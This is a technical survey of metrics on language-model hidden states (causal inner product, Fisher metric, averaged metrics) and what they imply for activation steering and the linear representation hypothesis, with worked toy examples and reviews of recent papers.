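Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with unembedding vectors "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The male→female direction is (1, 0) and the English→French direction is (1, 1), so the Euclidean angle between them is 45°. Adding (1, 0) to z raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1. The covariance matrix C of the four vectors has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and C^-1 sends (1, 0) to (4, −4). A step of (1, −1), which has the same direction, raises the log-odds of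 "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

N = C^-1 is one of many solutions. In d dimensions, an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d concepts orthogonal fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers are scales, one for each concept. Park, Choe and Veitch write that they have no principle for choosing these scales, and they set them all equal. The choice affects the steering direction for a score that combines several concepts, but not for any one of the d concepts alone.

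### Evidence from LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The inner product was tested on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts with 4 to 63 word pairs each. For 26 of the concepts, the direction between the two words in a pair aligned with the average direction of the concept's other pairs much better than the direction between two random words did. The exception was thing→part, as in "bus" and "seats".

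Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as verb endings, were not. The Euclidean product gave a similar picture in LLaMA-2, with some errors. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product didn't reflect meaning at all, while the causal one still did. The paper suggests this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

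They also steered 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". Adding a multiple of C^-1 g for male→female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word at a strength of 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. They don't report the same test with g itself, so this experiment doesn't show that the inner product made the difference.

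Later papers have also used this inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place contexts and tokens in a shared space. *When Language Representations Interact* covers 28 contrasts between languages in three models and reports that the language directions were largely separable under this inner product.

### Criticisms

The main criticism is that orthogonality is easy to find in a space with thousands of dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, challenge both this work and a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, arguing that the orthogonality in the follow-up is trivial in high dimensions and that random data give similar results. The cosine between two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so 27 unrelated directions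 would look nearly orthogonal by chance.

Golechha and colleagues also object that the definition admits a product under which any two different vectors are orthogonal. Strictly, no inner product can do this, since a vector is never orthogonal to twice itself. But for any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them orthogonal, so the existence of a suitable one is weak evidence. In its defence, C comes from the vocabulary alone, not from fitting the 27 concepts. The remaining overlaps between related concepts are better evidence than the zeros, because we wouldn't expect them by chance.

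In one of the original checks, Park, Choe and Veitch plotted w · (C^-1 g₁) against w · (C^-1 g₂) for every token and found no correlation for a separable pair of concepts, as their assumption requires. This check adds nothing to the comparison of concepts, because the covariance of the two quantities is g₁^T C^-1 C C^-1 g₂ = g₁^T C^-1 g₂, the inner product they had already measured.

The uniform draw from the vocabulary is also a strange choice for a model of text, because it gives a fragment of a rare word as much weight as "the". Park, Choe and Veitch chose it because separable concepts can be correlated in ordinary text, for instance if French text is disproportionately about men. They also point out that many tokens have several uses, such as "est", which is French for "is" but also begins "estuary".

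*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the claim that a model represents concepts linearly doesn't need an inner product, but the usual evidence for it does, because that evidence relies on cosines. The paper proves that no rule can convert covectors into movements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates without extra structure. The vocabulary covariance C can provide that structure. Under z → Az, C becomes A^-T C A^-1, just as H does, so the step C^-1 q is the same in any coordinates. Invariance therefore rules out the identity matrix but gives no reason to prefer the local metric to this global one.

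### Whitening hidden states instead

"Whitening" often means using the covariance of the hidden states themselves, which gives a different inner product. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applied this kind of whitening inside image classifiers. The similarity between images of different concepts, divided by the similarity between images of the same concept, averaged 0.35 with whitening and 0.94 in standard networks.

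For a movement δ, δ^T C δ is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with every token counted equally. If Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, δ^T Σ^-1 δ measures how unusual the movement is compared with the variation among those states. In the three-token model with "east", "west" and "north", suppose the hidden states are the four combinations (±2, −0.752 ± 0.1). Their variance is 4 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second, so whitening them makes a step along the second axis 20 times as long as an equal step along the first. Under C, it is only 15% longer. Whitening the hidden states helps keep edits close to states that real text produces, and it works at any layer, but it doesn't measure their effect on the output.

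### The local metric at a uniform prediction

C and the final-layer Fisher matrix H are both covariances of the unembedding vectors, but C weights all tokens equally, while H weights each token by its current probability. The two are equal when all tokens are equally likely. In a model without output biases, this happens at z = 0, where every logit is zero, so steering along C^-1 q uses the natural-gradient direction for z = 0 at every state. With output biases, the prediction at z = 0 is usually not uniform, and there may be no state where it is.

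That state is far from any that a trained model produces. A uniform prediction gives each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens a probability of 0.003%, so the model would have learned nothing about which words are common. The final normalisation gives every vector the same root-mean-square size before it applies the learned scales, so z stays well away from zero on real text.

Picozzi's spectra show how much H differs from C elsewhere. His prediction test used standardised coordinates, in which C is a multiple of the identity. If H were a multiple of C on ordinary text, all its eigenvalues in those coordinates would be equal. Instead, they fell roughly as one over rank, a fourfold drop between ranks 8 and 32.

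### The cost of steering under the wrong metric

Wang and colleagues derive what a wrong metric costs. Suppose someone uses a metric M to choose the step while the true metric is G. For a required change ρ in the score, the step is

δ_M = ρ M^-1 q / (q^T M^-1 q)

Substituting it into ½ δ^T G δ and dividing by the smallest possible value, ρ²/(2 q^T G^-1 q), gives the cost ratio:

R = (q^T M^-1 G M^-1 q)(q^T G^-1 q) / (q^T M^-1 q)²

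R is at least 1, with equality only when M^-1 q and G^-1 q are parallel. When M is the identity, R is the ratio behind Picozzi's predicted advantage over Euclidean steering, apart from damping. Replacing M^-1 q with a fixed steering vector v, such as CAA's difference of averages, gives the same ratio for that vector.

A second form of the ratio is easier to interpret. Let b_i be the eigenvalues of M^-1 G, which compare the true squared length with the assumed one in different directions. Then

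R = 1 + (variance of b) / (mean of b)²

where both averages use weights that depend on how q is spread over those directions. A metric that is wrong by the same factor everywhere costs nothing, because the required change in the score fixes the length of the step. The global product therefore isn't at fault for missing how H shrinks when the model becomes confident. It costs extra only if it gets the relative lengths wrong, and only in directions that q involves.

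The variance also has a limit. If the eigenvalues lie between a and b, then

R ≤ (a + b)² / (4ab)

The table applies both formulas to the three-token model, where C is diagonal with entries 0.67 and 0.89. The score has q = (1, 1). "Extra cost" is the amount by which the predicted KL divergence exceeds the minimum, and the ceiling is the largest value this amount could have for any q.

| State | Extra cost, global product | Ceiling | Extra cost, Euclidean | Ceiling |
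|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), all tokens equally likely | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| (0, −0.752), "east" and "west" equally likely | 40% | 41% | 23% | 23% |
| (2, −0.752), "east" at 95% | 3% | 38% | 1% | 39% |

At the second state, the global product does worse than no correction. C gives a step along the second axis a greater length than an equal step along the first, because "north" has a third of the probability in a uniform prediction. At this state "north" has only 10%, so a step along the second axis changes the prediction less than an equal step along the first. The best step moves 2.5 times as far along the second axis as along the first, the Euclidean step moves equally far along both, and the global step moves only 0.75 times as far along the second.

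The equal scales cause part of the problem. If we treat the two axes as separable concepts, different scales would give the best step here. But they would be wrong at the uniform state, so no single choice of scales works everywhere.

At the third state, both methods do almost as well as the best step because q = (1, 1) happens to lie almost along one eigenvector of the mismatch. For q = (1, 0), which measures only "east" against "west", both methods take the same step, which is 38% worse than the best one and close to the maximum for each method.

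In real models the ceiling is usually too high to be informative. For Euclidean steering, it is about a quarter of G's condition number when that number is large. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the ceiling on the ratio is about 12 million. Across that model's layers, the measured off-target KL under Euclidean steering was typically 1.3 times FishBack's.

A lower ceiling also can't explain why FishBack lost its advantage at the deepest layers of the larger models, because the condition numbers there still allow ratios of up to about 975 for Llama-3-8B and 725 for Qwen3-8B.

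These formulas measure small steps, and the three-token model can't show how the global product would perform in practice. Wang and colleagues compared G with the identity and with H, but not with C. A direct comparison at the final layer would take little compute, since C needs only one calculation per model.

### Averaging the metric over reference prompts

A metric averaged over real predictions is a middle course between C and a separate metric for every state. If we apply the same step δ to n prompts, the average predicted KL divergence is

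(1/n) Σ_i ½ δ^T G_i δ = ½ δ^T Ḡ δ

where Ḡ is the average of the prompts' metrics. For a step that has to serve all of these prompts, Ḡ is therefore the right metric and not just a cheaper substitute. It transforms correctly under a change of coordinates, because each G_i does.

Picozzi's shared hidden-state changes used such an average over four reference prompts, and disturbed those prompts about three to six times less than Euclidean updates did. He also tested the changes on eight unseen prompts by adding them to the hidden states without computing any gradients for those prompts. He used two objectives, preferring true statements and reducing sycophancy, at three strengths in BLOOM-560M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2-1.5B.

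The average score on the unseen prompts moved in the intended direction in all 24 combinations. A single update for both objectives also transferred in all four models, and again disturbed the reference prompts less.

This is good evidence that one solve can work for many prompts. But Picozzi measured the side effects on the four reference prompts, not on the eight he steered, so the results don't show how much the updates disturbed the steered answers. Four prompts also can't represent everything a model does.

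Reusing one averaged metric can give worse steps than using local metrics, even when the reference prompts are well chosen. Suppose we want to raise z₁ by 0.1 at both (−2, −0.752) and (2, −0.752). The best step is (0.1, −0.048) at the first point and (0.1, 0.048) at the second. In the averaged metric, the off-diagonal entries cancel, so the best shared step is (0.1, 0). This step changes the output distribution 38% more than the two separate steps do.

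Weighting the vocabulary covariance by token frequency gives a different matrix from averaging H over contexts. The covariance under the average prediction equals the average of H plus the covariance of the mean unembedding vector w̄ across contexts. In the example with two states, the average H has entries of 0.095 and 0.111, while the frequency-weighted covariance has 0.97 and 0.11. The frequency-weighted version gives the first axis about nine times the weight of the second because "east" and "west" are both common, even though the model predicts one of them with near certainty in each context.

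### Choosing between them

| | Euclidean | Global whitened product | Averaged metric | Local metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Nothing | The unembedding matrix | Jacobians and predictions for reference prompts | The Jacobian and prediction at the current state |
| How often to compute it | Never | Once per model | Once per layer and set of prompts | For every state, and often at every step |
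| Where it applies | Any layer | The final hidden state | Any layer | Any layer |
| Same undamped step in any coordinates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where it predicts KL for small steps | Nowhere in general | At a uniform prediction | On average over the reference prompts | At the current state |

Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work. Applying C directly to an earlier hidden state h would be the same mistake as applying H there without the Jacobian J. We could pull C back as J^T C J, but J varies with the hidden state, so the resulting inner product would no longer be global.

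Any fixed inner product fails inside attention. Yao and colleagues point out that we can multiply a head's query vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in its key vectors without changing the output. Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, allow fewer such changes, but still enough to alter angles. A metric pulled back from the output still works because it transforms along with the vectors.

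The global product suits questions about the vocabulary as a whole, such as whether two concept directions are related, because these don't involve a particular context. It also gives a quick first steering vector at the final layer when someone has word pairs but no prompts. It is a poor choice for estimating the side effects of an edit on a given prompt, because it doesn't depend on which tokens are likely there.

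The averaged metric is the natural choice for a steering vector or weight update that has to work on many prompts, provided the reference prompts cover the behaviour worth protecting. The local metric is worth its extra compute when the context matters, as in attribution, setting a KL limit for one prompt, or steering a single answer with as little disturbance as possible. Euclidean steering remains a sensible baseline for all of these. In the 8-billion-parameter models, it did about as well as the local metric at the deepest layers Wang and colleagues tested.

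## Whether concepts can have fixed directions when the metric changes

Much work on interpreting language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden space. If the metric changes between hidden states, it is not obvious how a concept's direction can stay the same, and the answer depends on what the direction is used for.

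### Reading, changing and comparing concepts

The hypothesis combines three claims that people often treat as one.

| Claim | What it requires | Does it need a metric? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed covector q reads the concept | The score is q · z plus a constant at every state | No |
| Adding one fixed vector v changes the concept | Adding v raises the score at every state | Only to derive v from q or to limit side effects |
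| The concept has a fixed angle to other concepts | The angle between their directions is the same at every state | Yes |

In the three-token model, z₁ is half the log-odds of "east" over "west", and z₂ is half the logit of "north". The covectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) read these two scores at every state, and adding (1, 0) to z always raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. But the angle between the two covectors depends on the state. Under the final-layer Fisher matrix H it is given by

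cos θ = q₁^T H^-1 q₂ / √( (q₁^T H^-1 q₁)(q₂^T H^-1 q₂) )

which gives 90° at (0, −0.752), 58° at (2, −0.752) and 122° at (−2, −0.752).

A varying metric therefore doesn't affect how we read a concept from a hidden state, but the angles between concept directions generally change with the metric. Adding a fixed steering vector changes a linear score by the same amount at every hidden state, but the resulting KL divergence and side effects vary.

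Training a linear probe doesn't need a metric, unless it uses weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean length of the probe q. Without weight decay, if we change the coordinates of z by an invertible matrix A, the best-fitting probe changes from q to A^-T q and makes the same predictions.

### Straight lines under a changing metric

At the final layer, the log-odds of token i over token j are (w_i − w_j) · z. They are linear in z however much H varies, so moving along a straight line in z changes every log-odds at a constant rate.

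Straight lines in the dual coordinates w̄ are different paths from straight lines in z. H is the derivative of w̄ with respect to z, so if H were constant, w̄ would be a linear function of z plus a constant. The straight line between two endpoints would then be the same path in both coordinate systems, with the same midpoint. Any gap between the midpoints is therefore evidence that H changes between the endpoints.

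Park and colleagues found such gaps in trained models, using the earlier examples of "Paris" and "Berlin" and of the black dog and the white dog. They compare interpolation in z to a logical AND, because it favours what both contexts allow, and interpolation in w̄ to an OR, because it keeps what either context allows. They conclude that a flat geometry can't capture the semantic structure of the hidden space. The experiments support this for distances, but the log-odds still changed linearly along the path in z.

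Park and colleagues call both kinds of straight line "geodesics", but note that neither is a shortest path under a metric. The table compares them with the shortest path between the states (−2, −0.752) and (2, −0.752).

| Path | Probability of "north" at the midpoint | Length under the Fisher metric |
|---|---|---|
| Straight in z | 0.100 | 2.60 |
| Straight in w̄ | 0.029 | 2.57 |
| Shortest | 0.045 | 2.56 |

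The path lengths are within 2% of each other, but the probability of "north" differs by more than a factor of three, so knowing that a path is close to the minimum length tells us little about how it changes the probability of a particular token.

### When one vector works at every state

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that two pairs of tokens have parallel difference vectors exactly when the log-odds within one pair are the same multiple of those within the other in every context. This ignores vector components that never affect a prediction. If the difference vectors are equal, so are the log-odds.

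If all the pairs for a concept share one difference vector g, then g measures the concept at every state, and adding v to z changes the log-odds in every pair by g · v. This condition is strict. In LLaMA-2, the difference vectors for most concepts were much better aligned than those of random pairs, but far from equal.

One steering direction causes the least KL divergence everywhere only if H^-1 g points the same way at every state, which a shared difference vector doesn't guarantee. The earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" meets this condition. If a is the log-odds of feminine over masculine and b is the log-odds of French over English, the four logits are 0, a, b and a + b. Gender and language are then independent in every prediction, and H is diagonal in the coordinates (a, b). Its entries shrink as the predictions become more certain, but the direction that changes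 gender with the least KL divergence always changes a alone. The angle between the two concepts also stays at 90°, so all three claims hold here even though the metric varies.

Adding a neutral token, such as "the", leaves all three claims true, including the 90° angle, but the best direction for changing gender now varies from state to state. The extra token requires another coordinate, c. Increasing c raises the logits of all four royal words relative to "the". The best small step that raises a by ρ now also lowers c by ρ times the feminine words' share of the four words' total probability. This correction keeps that total constant, and it grows as the feminine share rises.

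Suppose the four words together have 90% of the probability, and we use a fixed vector that changes only a. This vector causes 10% more KL divergence than the best step if feminine and masculine words are equally likely, and 90% more if the feminine words have 90% of the four words' probability. It still changes gender correctly, but it also moves probability between the royal words and "the".

### Earlier layers can reverse the effect

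At earlier layers, the concept covector can vary with the hidden state. If q gives the concept's score at the final layer, its counterpart at an earlier hidden state h is J^T q, where J is the Jacobian of the map from h to the final-layer state z. J generally depends on h, so adding the same vector to h can change the score by different amounts at different hidden states.

For example, suppose an earlier layer computes z₁ = h₁ + h₁². The states h₁ = 0 and h₁ = −1 both give z₁ = 0, so they produce the same prediction. Adding 0.1 to h₁ raises z₁ by 0.11 in the first state but lowers it by 0.09 in the second, so the same vector steers towards "east" in one context and "west" in the other.

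A probe can still read a concept linearly at such a layer. This doesn't determine whether adding a vector there changes the output, because the output depends on what the later layers compute.

### A patch of a sphere

No change of coordinates can make the metric constant in the three-token model. Each hidden state gives a different set of three probabilities, and together the states cover every set in which all three are positive. As Oozeer and colleagues explain, taking the square root of each probability maps these distributions onto part of a sphere. If the sphere is scaled to a radius of 2, distances along it equal Fisher–Rao distances.

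The corners of the patch represent certainty about "east", "west" or "north". Finite states can come as close to the corners as we like but never reach them. The corners form a triangle with three sides of length π and three right angles. A flat triangle with the same sides would have angles of 60° and a height of 2.72, whereas the height here is π. A constant metric is flat, and Gauss proved that a change of coordinates can't alter a surface's curvature. Therefore no change of coordinates, linear or not, makes this metric constant.

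A metric can vary without being curved. In the version of the royal-word example without "the", the metric becomes the identity at every state if we replace a with 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a feminine word, and do the same for French. It varied in the original coordinates only because they stretched some regions more than others.

A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the model's predictions form a surface inside a sphere of much higher dimension. That surface may be either flat or curved, even though the sphere itself is curved.

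### Weekdays and curved paths

Cyclic concepts are the best-known exceptions to fixed directions. Earlier work found that the hidden states for the days of the week form a ring. No single vector can represent "next day", because adding the same non-zero vector seven times never returns to the starting day. If the days are evenly spaced, the direction of each step differs by about 51° from that of the step before.

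This argument doesn't involve a metric. On a ring, no single vector can represent "next day" for every day, but there can still be a fixed vector from Monday to Tuesday. The ring also isn't evidence that the KL metric is curved, because a ring fits in a flat plane.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether steering should follow such curves. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the corresponding predictions. They then steered from one answer to another, either along the hidden-state curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the prediction curve.

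| Task | Correlation with distance between predictions, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural predictions, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve kept predictions about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than steering in a straight line did. Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, whereas straight-line steering often made it jump between answers that weren't neighbours.

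The correlations are less impressive than they look, because distances along both curves are sums over the same sequence of answers and will correlate strongly if the gaps between neighbours are fairly even. The steering comparison also favours the curve, because it passes through the average hidden state of every intermediate answer. Passing through "Tuesday" may not matter to someone who only wants to turn "Monday" into "Thursday".

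Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for hidden states that would produce predictions along the second curve, then checked whether those states followed the first. The fit (R²) was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is the closest of their tests to the pullback metric, because the output determines the path. However, they searched only within 32 dimensions where natural hidden states vary strongly, which limited how far the states they found could be from the first curve.

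They describe straight-line steering, curve-following and the backward search as shortest paths under three metrics. The first is Euclidean, the second makes distances shorter where natural hidden states are common, and the third is pulled back from the output. A straight line is the shortest path under any constant metric, so a global whitened inner product would give the same path between two given states as the Euclidean one. The density-based metric can't replace the KL metric, because it treats a step into a region that no text reaches as long, even though that step might barely change the prediction.

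### Seven states instead of a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether the hidden states between weekdays mean anything. They moved the hidden state around the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The output changed much more smoothly at layer 28, with fewer layers left to process the change.

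They also measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J from layer 2 to layer 28. Its square is the trace of J^T J, the Euclidean metric at layer 28 pulled back to layer 2. The norm had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes. So this pulled-back metric varies strongly around the ring, although it measures changes in a later hidden state, not in the output distribution.

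Gupta and colleagues then looked for concepts that might occupy the gaps. They considered time of day because late Monday is close to Tuesday, but 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. At even odds, it mostly moved hidden states inwards along one day's spoke, by 21% to 27%.

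There is good evidence for seven separate states for weekdays, but weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also found that the logits of weekday names explain only part of the pattern in sensitivity.

Two results support fixed vectors. First, adding a single "late–early" direction moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, with consistent effects across 12 prompts. Second, when all seven days were put into the same web-text excerpts, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven hidden states together. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the typical scatter within a day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The vector from one day to another is therefore similar in different contexts, even though the days form a ring.

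### Steering with directions that vary

Other methods let the steering direction vary for concepts with no obvious cycle. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel PCA, which finds the main patterns in nonlinear combinations of a hidden state's coordinates. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert the hidden state to kernel PCA coordinates.
2. Add a fixed vector, the difference between the averages for examples with and without the behaviour.
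3. Convert the result back to an ordinary hidden state.
4. Add back the part of the original hidden state that the conversion lost.

The direction is fixed in the new coordinates but varies in the old ones, so whether a direction is fixed depends on the coordinates. Dual steering similarly adds a fixed probe in the dual coordinates.

The table compares Curveball with adding the ordinary difference of averages. The first four rows give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. The last four give the increase in a score out of 100 given by another model.

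| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
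| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball beat linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one, although Raval and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms linear steering. Their table shows only how much the behaviour changed, so we can't tell from it which method disturbed the rest of the output less.

Their geometric evidence is weaker than the steering results. They trained autoencoders to compress hidden states into short codes, then divided the shortest-path distance between two hidden states by the straight-line distance between their codes. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But halving every code would double the ratio without changing the hidden states, so a flat space could also produce a ratio of 2. The distances also come from the shape of the data, not from the model's output.

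To explain why curved steering helps, researchers grouped the Llama model's hidden states for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster had its own best linear direction, often far from the overall one. But linear steering had worked better than curved steering for this behaviour in Llama, so evidently a method that follows different local directions is not guaranteed to outperform linear steering.

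Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, report that fixed directions can harm performance on unrelated tasks. Their method computes a direction for each hidden state from examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and steers less or not at all when few examples resemble the prompt. It beat earlier methods in nearly all combinations of four models and three goals, while largely preserving other abilities. The restraint on unfamiliar prompts could explain much of the preservation, and they also offer it as an add-on for other steering methods. (Their method treats hidden states as points on a sphere because the states have similar Euclidean lengths. This sphere is unrelated to the Fisher sphere above.)

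### When the vector measures something else

A fixed vector can also fail because it represents a different concept from the one its name suggests. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens with correctness, safety and social bias. They define an answer basin as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability. They hypothesize that directions labelled "correct" or "safe" mostly follow the mass the model gives to each answer.

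A steering vector for Gemma-3-4B was built by averaging the difference between hidden states for correct and wrong answers, using questions where the model already preferred the correct answer. When the same vector was added on new questions, whichever answer started with more probability gained more, even if it was the wrong one. This happened on both BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench.

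The correct answer was also the more probable one in every source question, so the vector could have captured either correctness or probability. Building the vector from questions where the correct answer is the more probable one only half the time would show whether a separate direction for correctness exists.

Their probe results support the same conclusion. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, correctness probes chose worse answers than a simple baseline when trained on questions where the correct answer had less mass, and better answers than the baseline when trained on questions where it had more. They also trained probes to rank answers by mass without using any correct answers. The table gives the share of ARC-Challenge science questions on which each method ranked the correct answer first.

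| Model | Average log-probability of the answer text | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

These probes are strong evidence for a covector that works across questions, though it measures probability rather than correctness. They don't show that the probes are more accurate than the model, because Yu and colleagues estimated probability mass from the model's choice of option letter, which may already be more accurate than the log-probability of the answer text.

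The reversal in steering can be explained without the metric. At the final layer, adding v changes the log-odds of token i over token j by (w_i − w_j) · v in every context, so the effect on a given pair of tokens can't reverse. In the experiment, the answers differed between questions and several layers followed the intervention, either of which could allow a reversal.

### Fixed vectors that work across prompts

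Despite these failures, many fixed vectors work. Picozzi's averaged updates moved the score in the intended direction on unseen prompts in all 24 combinations he tested. In FishBack's comparisons, some fixed vectors often reached their targets, though usually with more off-target KL than FishBack. These results fit the geometry, since a vector needs only a positive inner product with the local covector to raise a score at first, but must match the natural-gradient direction to raise it with the least KL divergence.

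In the earlier example of raising z₁ at two states with one shared step, the best directions at the two states are about 51° apart in the model's coordinates. The shared step still raises z₁ equally at both states, but it causes 38% more KL divergence than taking the best step at each.

### Linear properties that equivalent models share

A linear property may belong to a model's behaviour or only to one way of implementing it. Marconato and colleagues consider two models that give the same next-token distribution in every context, even if their hidden states have different numbers of dimensions. They set aside the parts of the hidden states and unembedding vectors that never affect the log-odds, then prove that an invertible linear map M relates what is left. If z and z̃ are the remaining parts of the two models' final hidden states, then z = M z̃.

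This result separates the three claims about directions:

- If q reads a concept in the first model, M^T q reads it in the second, because q · z = (M^T q) · z̃.
- Adding v in the first model has the same effect as adding M^-1 v in the second.
- Euclidean angles can differ between the models. Angles under H agree for any given context, because H changes to M^T H M, but they can still vary from one context to another.

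Marconato and colleagues apply the theorem to a property called relational linearity. Suppose we add the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. The property holds if the part of the final hidden state that determines the answer is a linear function of the final hidden state before the question, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier state can then predict the odds of "yes" over "no". Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have this property for a given question or none do, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

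The guarantee is weaker for parallel difference vectors, which have to stay parallel only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Yet researchers often find that they are also parallel in plots of the full vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that trained models have little variation outside that part, perhaps because of their size or training.

The proof assumes that the two models share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do. It also covers only the final hidden state, so two models with identical predictions could still differ in whether a concept has a fixed direction at the middle layers, where people usually apply steering.
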